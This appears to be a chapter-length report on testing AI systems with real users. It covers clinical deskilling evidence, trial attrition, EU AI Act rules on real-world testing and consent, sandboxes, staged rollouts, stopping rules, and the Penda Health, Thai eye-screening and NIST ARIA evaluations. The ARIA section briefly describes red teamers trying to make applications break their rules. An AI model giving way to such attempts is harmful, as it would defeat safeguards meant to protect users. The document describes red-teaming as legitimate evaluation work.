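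The best-measured example from real work comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures (226 of 795) in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

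The study did not assign patients or doctors at random, so something other than AI may have caused the drop in detection. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections. Patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures, such as adenomas per procedure, did not fall significantly. Because the study included only 19 doctors, a change in a few people's habits could also explain much of the drop. The result justifies a better study but does not prove that AI erodes skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, have since taken up the question in a prospective trial, where researchers plan the measurements before collecting the data.

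If the loss of skill is real, earlier trials may have made AI look more helpful than it was. Yuichi Mori, the Polish study's senior author, told The ASCO Post, in *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, that doctors in those trials may already have been worse at working without AI because they had used it so much. A comparison group with no recent exposure to AI would avoid the problem.

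### Common failures and their remedies

Many participants are paid volunteers with nothing at stake. They may try less hard than someone whose rent depends on the answer, or use the system more than they otherwise would. Velez and colleagues paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, which probably gave the system more chances to persuade them than ordinary use would. Researchers can address these problems by recruiting people with a real need, paying them the same whatever they decide, and recording a choice that requires them to give something up, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with donations.

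Dropout can undo random assignment if different kinds of people leave each group. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group missed the final survey, perhaps because the bonus for completing the abstinence was $80 in the two-week group and $5.71 in the one-day group. The researchers reweighted the results to allow for dropout and got similar estimates, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people left. Long studies rely on these corrections more because they tend to lose more people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year, and only 37.1% came back for the second survey.

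In the city's study, the chatbot group would have about 23 more abandoned claims than the other group. If 5% of the chatbot group dropped out of the study, the city would lose data on 116 people, easily enough to hide the difference. The city can reduce this risk by offering both groups the same payments and by taking the main outcome from its claims records, with residents' permission, rather than from a survey. It should count everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including those who stopped using the chatbot. It can also recalculate the result assuming that everyone missing from the chatbot group abandoned a claim.

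Researchers often exclude vulnerable people from studies to protect them, so the results are least informative about the people most at risk. Kirk and colleagues studied the general population and caution that vulnerable users may be harmed in other ways. Even in their sample, a worrying minority, about 23% of participants, came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the averages didn't show. The relationship-seeking versions produced roughly one extra case for every 23 people who used them. A team can run a smaller, separate study with people at higher risk, recruited through organisations that already support them, with trained staff present and a strict stopping rule. Until then, it shouldn't claim that its results apply to them.

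The developer may also replace the model before the results appear, as the lag Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured in medical trials suggests. Testing several models at once helps. Hackenburg and colleagues tested six, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and showed that the models' advantage over humans did not depend on any single one.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest a cheaper remedy: once a study with people has linked a model's behaviour to an effect on users, testers can check new models for that behaviour without recruiting anyone. Kirk and colleagues did something similar when they scored 100 models for relationship-seeking, on a scale where 0 is the unadjusted Llama model and 1 is its most relationship-seeking version. Users' attachment peaked at about 0.5. The median model released in 2025 scored 0.28, and scores were rising. Applying the trial's results to newer models assumes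 that people respond to them as they did to the adjusted Llama. The researchers could check this by repeating the trial with a small group and a current model.

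## Consent, law and ethics when the public is part of the test

Everyone in the city's controlled study would have agreed to take part. A field trial, in which residents use the chatbot for real claims, also affects people who were never asked to take part, even if every user has signed a consent form. A son who interprets for his mother may end up typing in his own income. A volunteer at the advice charity may spend an afternoon on claims that the chatbot has muddled.

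### New technology as a social experiment

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that introducing a technology is a social experiment if people have too little experience of using it to judge its risks and benefits. Google Glass was experimental in this sense, unlike a new bridge of a familiar design.

Van de Poel's argument starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described. Early on, developers can easily change a technology but don't know how it will affect society. Once they know, so many people and organisations may depend on it that changing it is very hard. Better prediction helps, but some effects will still come as a surprise. Van de Poel therefore favours introducing a technology gradually, watching its effects and adjusting it.

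Medical researchers ask each participant for informed consent, which is difficult to do when the public is part of the test. Organisers may not be able to identify everyone a technology will affect. Even if they could, requiring everyone's consent would let one person veto something that benefits thousands. Nobody can fully inform people about risks that are still unknown. Van de Poel instead derives sixteen conditions from the principles behind medical research ethics.

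| Principle | Conditions for an acceptable experiment |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits remains. 2. Organisers monitor data and risks while protecting privacy. 3. They can change or stop the experiment, and are willing to. 4. They contain risks as far as is reasonable. 5. They scale up deliberately. 6. They stay flexible and avoid getting locked in to the technology. 7. They don't weaken society's ability to cope with surprises. |
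| Doing good | 8. It is reasonable to expect some social benefit. 9. Everyone knows who is responsible for what. |
| Respecting autonomy | 10. The people in the experiment are informed. 11. A democratically legitimate body approves it. 12. The people in it can influence how it runs and whether it stops. 13. They can withdraw. |
| Justice | 14. Vulnerable people stay out, get extra protection or particularly benefit. 15. Hazards and benefits are fairly shared. 16. Harm is reversible or, failing that, compensated. |

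Condition 11 replaces individual consent with a collective decision. In the invented city, the elected council could approve the trial, but most voters don't claim benefits and might accept risks on behalf of those who do. Conditions 12 to 16 are meant to prevent that. Condition 13, that people can withdraw, is hard to meet for bystanders, since the charity's volunteers could withdraw only by turning residents away. Van de Poel calls the list a first attempt, and it includes no way to decide between conditions that conflict.

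In *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions*, Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues (2025) turn the conditions into procedures for AI in schools. They argue that research ethics committees don't currently consider the risks particular to AI. For example, a committee might check that pupils had consented to personalised exercises without asking whether the exercises would crowd out group work. Their procedures include moving from small controlled tests to larger field experiments, looking for side effects, and explaining beforehand why the system should work. They also want ethics committees to pass some decisions to a public body, for instance when early tests suggest that a school could become dependent on the system. Scrutiny increases with how much control teachers hand over to the system. The proposal is conceptual, so it doesn't show whether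 committees using it would catch more harm.

### Releasing a system without a trial

One objection to strict rules for trials is that releasing a system without a trial is also an experiment, but with worse records. Van de Poel's account supports this, since it treats ordinary releases as experiments. Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), a philosophy blog, illustrates the point by asking why the iPhone went on sale without the years of trials that a new cancer drug would need.

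Suppose, as in the controlled study, that the city's chatbot raises the share of eligible residents who wrongly abandon a claim from 1% to 2%. If 10,000 eligible residents used it in its first year, about 100 more would abandon their claims, and without a comparison group the city might never find out. In a trial with 2,316 residents in the chatbot group, about 23 more would abandon their claims. With the adviser's follow-up calls, most of those 23 residents might lose only some time.

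A much smaller trial would harm fewer people, but it wouldn't necessarily be more ethical, because the city would probably miss the effect and might release the chatbot anyway. Trials therefore need sound methods for ethical as well as scientific reasons, a point van de Poel takes from the literature on medical trials.

The objection is a good reason not to make trials so difficult that organisations skip them. But it holds only if the system will be released with or without a trial. The city could instead keep its leaflet and telephone line, and then the trial has to be justified by what residents stand to gain from it.

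### What EU law requires of a trial

The EU's AI Act sets the EU's rules for testing AI on the public, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended with effect from 27 July 2026. The rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include those in certain regulated products and those used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring or helping public authorities assess who is eligible for benefits. A chatbot that only advises residents might not count as high-risk, so a city in the EU would need legal advice.

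Article 60 of the EU AI Act covers tests outside a *regulatory sandbox*, a scheme in which an authority supervises the development and testing of new products. An amendment extended the article to more products, including medical devices. The duties below fall mainly on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed.

| Subject | What the provider must do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
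| Plan | Submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act | The Commission is responsible for specifying what the plan must contain |
| Approval | Get the authority's approval for the plan and the test | No answer within 30 days counts as approval, unless national law doesn't allow this |
| Registration | Register the test in an EU database | Tests in law enforcement, migration and border control go in a section the public can't see |
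| Time | Finish within six months | The provider can add six months by notifying the authority and explaining why |
| Reversible outcomes | Make sure that people can reverse and disregard the system's outputs | Someone may already have acted on an output |
| Oversight | Appoint qualified people with the training and authority to oversee the test | The provider and its partners choose them, though the authority can inspect without warning |

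The provider must also protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, report serious incidents, and suspend or end the test if it can't reduce the risk immediately. The provider remains liable for damage. Article 60 leaves existing ethics review requirements in place but doesn't add any.

Approval by silence is a weak safeguard if the authority is short of staff. The time limit makes sense for an untested product, but it prevents a trial from following anyone for more than a year, which may be too short to detect slow harms.

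The testing rules have applied since 2 August 2026, but after changes to the timetable, most requirements for high-risk uses such as assessing benefit claims don't start until 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring systems already in use by December 2027 into line, unless they significantly change the design sooner. It appears that a city could now release a high-risk chatbot to everyone without meeting those requirements, while a six-month trial would need a plan, approval and consent. Data protection law would still apply to both. A provider might argue that the testing rules don't bind it yet either, because the article that defines high-risk systems has also been postponed.

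### Consent and its exceptions

Article 61 of the EU AI Act requires people's informed consent before they take part in a test outside a sandbox. The provider must explain, clearly and concisely, what the test is for, how long it will last, what inconvenience it may cause, and how to have an output reversed or disregarded. Participants get a dated copy of their consent. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and can ask for the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data. The amending regulation left this article unchanged.

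Under the explicit exception for law enforcement, police can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, provided that neither the test nor its outcome harms the people tested and that their data is deleted afterwards. But people who don't know about a test can't withdraw from it or report that it harmed them, so the safeguard against harm depends heavily on the authority's checks.

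A less obvious gap is consent from bystanders. The Act requires consent from the "subjects" of a test, and defines a subject as someone who participates in it. The mother who uses the chatbot is a subject. Her son might be one if he types for her, but the volunteer who sorts out her claim a week later almost certainly isn't.

The EU AI Act's new Article 60a lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as cars, aircraft and, since the amendment, machinery. A state that does so must adopt a testing framework and notify the Commission before using it. The provider and the authority must agree on a plan, so the authority's silence doesn't count as approval. Most of Article 60's other conditions also apply, including consent, the time limit and oversight.

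The full amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 60a leaves out the requirement for reversible outcomes. The omission has a practical reason, since nobody can reverse a car's decision to brake after it has braked. But it removes a protection from the tests most likely to cause physical injury, and a pedestrian near a test car hasn't consented to the test. National frameworks will have to make up for the lost protection through their general duty to protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

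### Sandboxes in the EU and the UK

Each EU country must have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, either its own or one shared with other countries. Older commentaries give the original deadline of 2 August 2026. Others may give 2 December 2027, which the Council of the EU proposed during negotiations, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Commission must also adopt common rules for how sandboxes work. These rules were still in draft when the EU's data protection supervisor commented on them in March 2026 (EDPS, 2026).

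In a sandbox, the provider and the authority agree on a plan, which can include testing on the public. The authority gives guidance and can suspend the test. A provider that follows the plan and the guidance in good faith is protected from administrative fines under the Act but is still liable for damage to others. At the end, the authority writes an exit report, which the provider can use as evidence that its system complies with the law.

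A sandbox can also let a public body use data it otherwise couldn't. For instance, the city might want to test its chatbot on old telephone transcripts. The Act allows such reuse for certain purposes, including better public services, if anonymous or synthetic data wouldn't be adequate. The city would have to keep the transcripts in an isolated system, delete them afterwards, and make sure the testing didn't lead to decisions about the people in them.

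In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs a sandbox for medical AI called the AI Airlock. It began in 2024 with a pilot that included software that drafts part of a radiologist's report and a service that monitors AI tools in hospitals. The pilot was meant to help the regulator work out how to assess such products, not to find out whether patients do better with them.

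On 23 November 2026 the MHRA announced a new Airlock for mental health, run with the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the health service. *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (MHRA, 2026) cites research in which 37% of adults said they had used an AI chatbot for help with their mental health. Only some of these products may count as medical devices in law, depending on their purpose. The Airlock will bring together developers, clinicians and people who have experienced mental health problems, and NICE can try new methods without affecting its live assessments. The Airlock is still inviting applications, so it has no results yet.

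### Research ethics and the SANDBOX Act in the United States

The United States relies mainly on older rules for research on people. Under the Common Rule, an independent committee called an institutional review board must approve most research on people that the federal government conducts or funds. The rule usually does not cover a company that tests a product on its own users with its own money, although separate rules cover trials of drugs and medical devices.

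For a week in 2012, in its best-known experiment, Facebook reduced the number of positive or negative posts that about 690,000 users saw, to find out whether this changed the mood of what they wrote. It relied on its general terms of use for consent. Cornell University researchers were involved, but the university decided that its ethics board didn't need to review the project because Facebook had collected the data.

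Government trials can also go ahead without full review. The Common Rule exempts many federally supported studies of public benefit programmes, including studies of how people apply. An American version of the city's trial could well be exempt, even though participants might lose their rent money if something went wrong.

Congress has also debated whether to suspend rules for companies testing AI. As introduced by Senator Ted Cruz in September 2025, the SANDBOX Act would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal regulations, renewable for up to ten years in total. Applicants would have to describe the risks and how they would reduce them. Supporters argue that old rules block useful products that the rules' drafters never imagined. Opponents, including the consumer group Public Citizen, object that companies could test products on the public with fewer protections.

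### Do sandboxes protect the public?

The best argument for sandboxes is that regulators learn about a product while its developer can still change it. A regulator that sees a chatbot only after a scandal has to rely on complaints and what the company chooses to disclose. EU authorities must also publish annual reports on their sandboxes, or summaries of those reports, so other developers and regulators can learn from incidents.

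Critics can point to the incentives that sandboxes create for providers and authorities. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warns that providers may choose the least strict sandbox and that some authorities will have fewer resources than others. Participation in one country's sandbox is supposed to have the same legal effect across the EU, which makes a lenient one more attractive. The authority also has to help the provider reach the market while deciding whether to stop the test. It can publish an exit report only if the provider agrees, so residents may never learn what happened in a test that involved them.

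The EU's sandboxes remove the threat of some fines but leave the underlying duties and liability in place, while the SANDBOX Act would let companies set aside the rules. That makes the EU's approach easier to defend, and it would be easier still if exit reports were public by default, with trade secrets removed.

### A checklist for the benefits chatbot

The law sets a minimum, and in the invented city it would not cover some of the people most likely to be harmed. The city's team could settle the following points before the first resident takes part.

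| Issue | What to arrange | How to check that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Explain the trial in all six languages, aloud for anyone who has difficulty reading. Have library or charity staff ask for consent, not the officer who will decide the claim. | Ask residents to explain in their own words what the chatbot does and what happens if they refuse. |
| Bystanders | Tell relatives and the charity about the trial, pay for the charity's extra hours, and give both a contact who can get problems fixed. Delete details about other people that the claim doesn't need. | Ask volunteers each week what the trial has cost them. |
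| Children | Limit the trial to adults, and offer an interpreter so that no child has to do the job. Collect children's details only where the form requires them. | Record how often a child helps with a session. |
| Compensation | Set aside money for lost or late payments, and don't make residents prove that the chatbot was at fault. | Have an adviser phone everyone who started a claim and didn't finish it. |
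| Withdrawal | Let residents switch to the telephone line at any point and keep their original claim date. Tell them beforehand which records the city must keep by law. | Compare how long claims take for those who leave and those who stay. |

Consent is difficult here because the organisation asking for it also controls the resident's income. Some people will agree because they think refusing could count against them, even if they are told it won't. If almost nobody refuses, the city should find out whether residents feel free to refuse.

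Compensation is difficult because comparing the chatbot group with the control group shows how many extra people the chatbot harmed, but not which ones. In a trial with 2,316 eligible residents in the chatbot group, about 46 would wrongly abandon a claim, and about 23 of them would have done so with the leaflet too. The city couldn't tell which, so it would have to compensate all 46. If each lost £300, that would cost £13,800, which the city should include in the trial's budget from the start.

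## Running a field trial

Once the invented city has legal permission and residents' consent for a field trial, it must decide how many people to expose first. The safest approach is to start with very few and add more only when the results meet conditions set in advance.

### Four stages

| Stage | What it reveals | Who is exposed | What must hold before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running: the system works on live cases, but nobody sees or acts on its outputs | Errors on real cases, missing data, breakdowns at busy times | Nobody receives its advice, though it processes people's data | Serious errors are no more common than those of staff on the same cases |
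| Small supervised pilot: staff check what the system does as people use it | What people misunderstand, and how the system fits into the working day | A few dozen users, and the staff beside them | Staff caught every serious error, and have practised switching the system off |
| Introduction site by site, in random order | Whether people do better or worse than at sites still waiting | Everyone who uses the sites that have started | Results are not worse than at the waiting sites by more than an agreed margin |
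| Staged release: successively larger groups get access | Rare faults, and strain on other services | A growing share of the public | No stopping rule has been met, and slow harms have had time to appear |

A chatbot is awkward to run in shadow because it needs a user to respond to. The city could pass what callers say on its telephone line to the chatbot while a human adviser handles the call, then compare the chatbot's answers with the adviser's. This tests the chatbot's answers better than its ability to ask for the information it needs, because the adviser's questions would draw out details that the chatbot might not have asked for, much as an overly helpful simulated user would volunteer them.

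Suppose 300 of these calls involve an appeal deadline and the chatbot gets every one right. Its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, because when no errors appear in n independent cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/n. At that rate, if 200 residents ask about appeals each month, about two of them would get a wrong deadline.

In the pilot, 40 residents might use the tablet at the benefits office while an adviser reads each reply. The adviser will prevent most of the damage, so good outcomes are weak evidence of what would happen without her. The city should count the errors she corrects as well as those that reach residents. It should also switch the chatbot off on a busy afternoon to see whether the telephone line can handle the extra calls.

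Statisticians call the third stage a *stepped-wedge trial*. If the city has 12 benefits offices, it could draw lots and introduce the chatbot at three more each month until all have it. Suppose the share of claims that succeed rises from 45% to 50% at the first three offices, but from 45% to 52% at the nine still waiting, because of a national publicity campaign. Compared with the waiting offices, the chatbot has lowered the success rate by two percentage points, although the first three offices' results alone would have made it look helpful. Drawing lots matters because the keenest offices would otherwise go first, and they might have improved even without the chatbot.

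This design needs more people than one that assigns residents individually, because residents at the same office share staff and a neighbourhood, so their results tend to be similar. In a simple comparison between offices, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of residents per office and ρ measures how similar their results are. With 200 residents per office and a ρ of only 0.01, the factor is about 3, so 2,400 residents provide about as much information as 800 assigned individually. The design also leaves no comparison group once the last offices start.

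Staged release is mainly useful for finding rare faults. Suppose a fault affects one chat in 1,000, and the city expects 20,000 chats a month once everyone has access. If 1% of residents have access, the fault has an 18% chance of occurring at least once in a month. The chance rises to 63% with 5% of residents and to over 99% with 25%, though somebody still has to notice the fault. The city should choose the early groups at random, because volunteers will probably be more confident with computers than the residents who come later.

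### Writing a stopping rule

A stopping rule specifies a harm, how many cases of it trigger action, and what that action is. "We will stop if serious problems arise" is too vague, because the people running a trial can usually find a reason to call a problem minor.

Suppose 500 eligible residents will use the chatbot without supervision. About 1% of residents wrongly abandon a claim with the leaflet and telephone line, so the city should expect about five cases even if the chatbot does no harm. It decides to stop at the tenth. If the true rate is p, the chance of stopping is:

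P(stop) = 1 − Σ C(500, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to 9

Here C(500, k) is the number of ways to choose k residents from 500.

| True rate of wrongly abandoned claims | Expected cases among 500 | Chance of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, the same as now | 5 | 3% |
| 2% | 10 | 54% |
| 3% | 15 | 93% |

The city can check the count every day without causing extra false alarms, because a running total never falls and the 3% covers the whole trial. With repeated significance tests, each new look adds another chance of a false alarm unless the team corrects for it.

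The rule reacts slowly to a very bad start, so the city adds a second rule, which stops the trial if four of the first 100 residents wrongly abandon a claim. A harmless chatbot has about a 2% chance of triggering it, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 5%. For some harms, one case is enough to stop the trial. If the chatbot shows a resident somebody else's records, for example, the city should stop that day.

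Even with both rules, the city could easily miss a doubling of the harm. A stopping rule limits the damage from a bad system, but completing the trial without triggering the rule doesn't show that the system is safe.

A good rule for stopping the trial can also be useless if results arrive too late. If 100 residents join each week and the city waits 30 days to see who has claimed, more than 400 will have started before it learns the first outcomes. An adviser could instead phone, within two days, anyone who leaves the chat without claiming. Someone who isn't responsible for the launch should count the cases, and the plan should cover what happens to residents who are halfway through a claim when the trial stops.

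### An AI assistant in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has taken a tool called AI Consult through several of these stages. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check an officer's notes during a visit.

In February 2024, Penda introduced a first version that gave feedback when an officer clicked a button. Penda's quality team then audited 100 randomly chosen cases. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team rated 85 responses as good or outstanding and 14 as neutral, and couldn't assess one case. The team found no harmful advice, but with only 99 cases assessed, the true rate could have been as high as 3%.

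In live use, officers used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored feedback that was correct and useful. Checking the advice alone would not have revealed this problem. Penda rebuilt the tool to run in the background and show a green, yellow or red signal. Officers can ignore a yellow signal, but must acknowledge a red one before they continue.

Trying the new version with working clinicians led to more changes:

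- Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The tool now checks each part of the record as the officer finishes it.
- Acknowledging one red alert could trigger another check on notes the officer was still writing, which produced a further alert. Engineers had to break the loop.
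- The tool gave red alerts for gaps in a patient's history that were real but that officers in a busy clinic couldn't always fill. Penda relaxed the threshold so that officers wouldn't start ignoring every alert.

Korom and colleagues then compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent doctors read a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had the tool. The effect grew after Penda began encouraging officers to use it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain.

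The researchers came from Penda and OpenAI, which both had an interest in the result. A bigger concern is that the doctors judged care from written records. The tool prompts officers to write better records, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care.

A randomised trial has since looked at what happened to patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer who used the tool with one patient might apply what she learned to the next. The team still had to exclude 306 patients who saw officers from both groups.

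The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw failure rate was higher with AI but the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the comparison group, while another had 90 and 585.

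The adjusted estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but anything from 13 fewer to one more is plausible. Researchers also lost track of 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other. That difference of 32 patients is larger than the difference of eight in treatment failures, which is another reason to be cautious about drawing a conclusion in either direction.

Experts were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes appropriate in the AI group. The tool improved the records in both studies, but neither study showed a clear benefit to patients. There was little room for improvement, because about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without the tool. Some benefits would also be too rare for the trial to detect. For example, one clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch a baby's heart defect that she would have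 missed on any other day.

The trial also showed that officers often did not fully follow good advice. A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases, and the panel thought the officers' decision on whether to follow it was justified in 28.4%. As in the Oxford medical-advice experiment, a more accurate model would not fix most of this problem.

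Six patients died during the trial and 27 were admitted to hospital. An independent review linked none of these events to the tool. Among the patients the team analysed, 14 in the AI group and 17 in the comparison group died or were admitted to hospital. Without a comparison group, the 14 cases in the AI group might have seemed like a reason to stop the trial.

### An eye-screening tool that failed on site

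Google's trial of an eye-screening tool in Thailand went worse. The tool screened for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. In earlier tests it had matched specialists, with accuracy above 90%. Nurses in Thai clinics already photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, but results could take weeks. The tool was supposed to deliver them within minutes.

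A Google team led by Emma Beede watched an AI eye-screening tool in use at 11 clinics and published its findings in 2020. Nurses put 1,838 images through the tool in the first six months, and it rejected 21% of them as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly. Under the trial's rules, a patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a day off work for someone with healthy eyes. Slow internet connections delayed screening, and on one day a two-hour outage cut the number of people screened from 200 to 100. Some nurses began discouraging patients from taking part.

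The developers had sensibly designed the tool to refuse blurred images so that it wouldn't guess. This caution caused harm when combined with dim photographs and a rule that sent every patient whose image was rejected to a distant hospital. Google later changed the rule so that specialists reviewed the rejected images first.

Shadow running in two or three of the clinics would probably have revealed the rejected images and slow connections before any patient made a wasted journey. It would not have shown that nurses would turn patients away, because they had no reason to do so until the tool's decisions had consequences.

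### NIST's pilot with stand-in tasks

Trials with real stakes are slow, and each covers one tool in one place. NIST tried a more general approach in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. The first pilot, ARIA 0.1, put different AI applications through the same tests. Five organisations submitted seven applications (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*).

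NIST did not want to expose people to dangerous material or use anyone's private data, so it chose harmless tasks that stood in for serious risks. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, describe three:

| Task | What the application had to do | Risk it stood in for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without revealing later events | Giving out dangerous or private information |
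| Meal Planner | Suggest food that suits a person's diet and allergies | Serving some groups of people worse than others |
| Pathfinder | Plan a trip using correct facts | Stating falsehoods with confidence |

Each application went through three levels of testing. In model testing, NIST sent it a short script of three messages about the series *Friends*, eight about a Fourth of July cookout, or five about a trip to Baltimore. In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules, for instance by getting it to plan a drive from San Diego to Honolulu. In field testing, people used it for a series, meal or trip they chose themselves, then filled in a questionnaire. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) report 51 red teamers and 19 field testers in *Branching Out*.

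Annotators then read the conversations without being told which level each came from. They recorded a violation if an application gave out something it should have withheld or withheld something it should have given. NIST (2025) reports 1,582 annotations by seven people across 508 conversations. Of the annotators' 630 yes-or-no answers about violations, 185 (29%) were yes. In a smaller set of calibrated judgements, 49 of 267 (18%) were yes. The two sets may cover different conversations. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use, because the annotated conversations include red teamers' attacks.

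### Working through the risk scores

NIST converted the annotations and questionnaire answers to a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk. It published worked results for three applications, each on a different task. The last column below is a new calculation from those results, using only the five questions that annotators answered at both the model-testing and field-testing levels.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall | Field testing, five shared questions |
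|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 | 2.13 |
| TV | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 2.88 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 | 2.84 |

The overall score is the highest, and therefore worst, of the three levels' scores, so a good result at one level doesn't offset a bad one at another. Within a level, the score is mostly an average. For example, annotators scored the TV application's field tests on seven questions, with an average of 3.58. The field testers' answers gave five more scores: 5.00 for unhelpful, 1.67 for inaccurate, 5.00 for incomplete, 5.00 for dissatisfying and 0.00 for revealing spoilers. NIST took the median of these, 5.00, instead of the average. The field-testing score is the average of 3.58 and 5.00, which is 4.29.

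Greenberg and colleagues confirm these rules, and the published figures fit them. Using the average of the testers' five scores (3.33) instead of the median would have lowered the field-testing score to 3.46. Red teaming would then have been the worst level, and the TV application's overall score would have been 3.55.

On the five questions used in both tests, the TV application did only a little worse with people (2.88) than in the scripted test (2.29). The gap in its overall scores is much larger (4.29 compared with 2.29), mostly because NIST added a questionnaire and more annotation questions when testing with people. One of the extra questions, about low-value information, produced field-testing scores of 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 for three different applications, which suggests that it measured something about the annotation rather than the applications.

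Field testers typically rated the application's helpfulness in the middle of the seven-point scale and strongly disagreed that it had revealed spoilers. It may have withheld so much about the plot that its answers contained little information. However, annotators recorded some violations in these conversations. In some cases the application may have withheld harmless information, but a person who hasn't seen a series may also fail to recognise a spoiler, just as a resident may not know that a deadline is wrong.

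The meal planner's gap is in the opposite direction and remains when only the shared questions are compared. Its score on those questions fell from 6.30 in the scripted test to 2.84 in field testing. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, that the model may have handled isolated scripted messages badly, or that the script was unlike real meal planning. The first explanation can't account for the fall on the shared questions, because annotators scored those in both tests. The script does look odd, as one message asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better".

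The pilot had so few messages and testers that chance could also have changed any of these scores substantially. The scores don't yet include any measure of uncertainty, and NIST warns against using them to compare the applications, which did different tasks. The pilot provides little evidence about how safe the applications were. Its main contribution is a method that others can inspect and use to recalculate the scores.

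### What mild tasks can show about serious harm

A stand-in task is useful if the mild and serious cases depend on the same ability. An application that forgets a nut allergy during a conversation will probably also forget a more important restriction. In *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) point out that NIST has used this approach elsewhere. Since 1996 it has tested speaker recognition on recorded telephone speech rather than in a bank's fraud department.

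The TV task is harder to defend as a substitute for dangerous information. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with weapons, but few train them to keep the plot of *Friends* secret. A model could therefore reveal every plot twist and still refuse to help with a weapon. It could also keep the plot secret because of a simple instruction that a determined attacker would get around. In both cases, the spoiler result would be a poor guide to how well the model protects dangerous information.

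People also behave differently when the stakes are low. Field testers risk seeing a spoiler, not losing a home, so they have little reason to panic, hide something or keep pushing after a refusal. The task can show whether people notice an error when they are relaxed, but not what they do when they are frightened or how badly the error hurts them.

NIST planned to check in each round of the programme how well the tasks represented the underlying risks. One way would be to test several applications on both a mild stand-in task and a safe version of the serious one, such as protecting invented medical records, and see whether the same applications fail both. Until someone does this, failing a stand-in task is a reason to investigate further, and passing one is weak evidence of safety.

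The original plan mentioned later rounds with several thousand field testers, but NIST doesn't appear to have published results from any such round. Its newer evaluation platform, described in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), grades models on exclusive data, so it is closer to a model test than a field trial.

### FRAME: trials at a larger scale

Reva Schwartz and Gabriella Waters, who helped design ARIA, now lead the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), which is attempting to run such tests on a larger scale. FRAME is based at Virginia State University and managed with the company Civitaas Insights. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) argues that organisations currently have to choose between large tests of models and small studies of users, and that few can afford to run large trials themselves.

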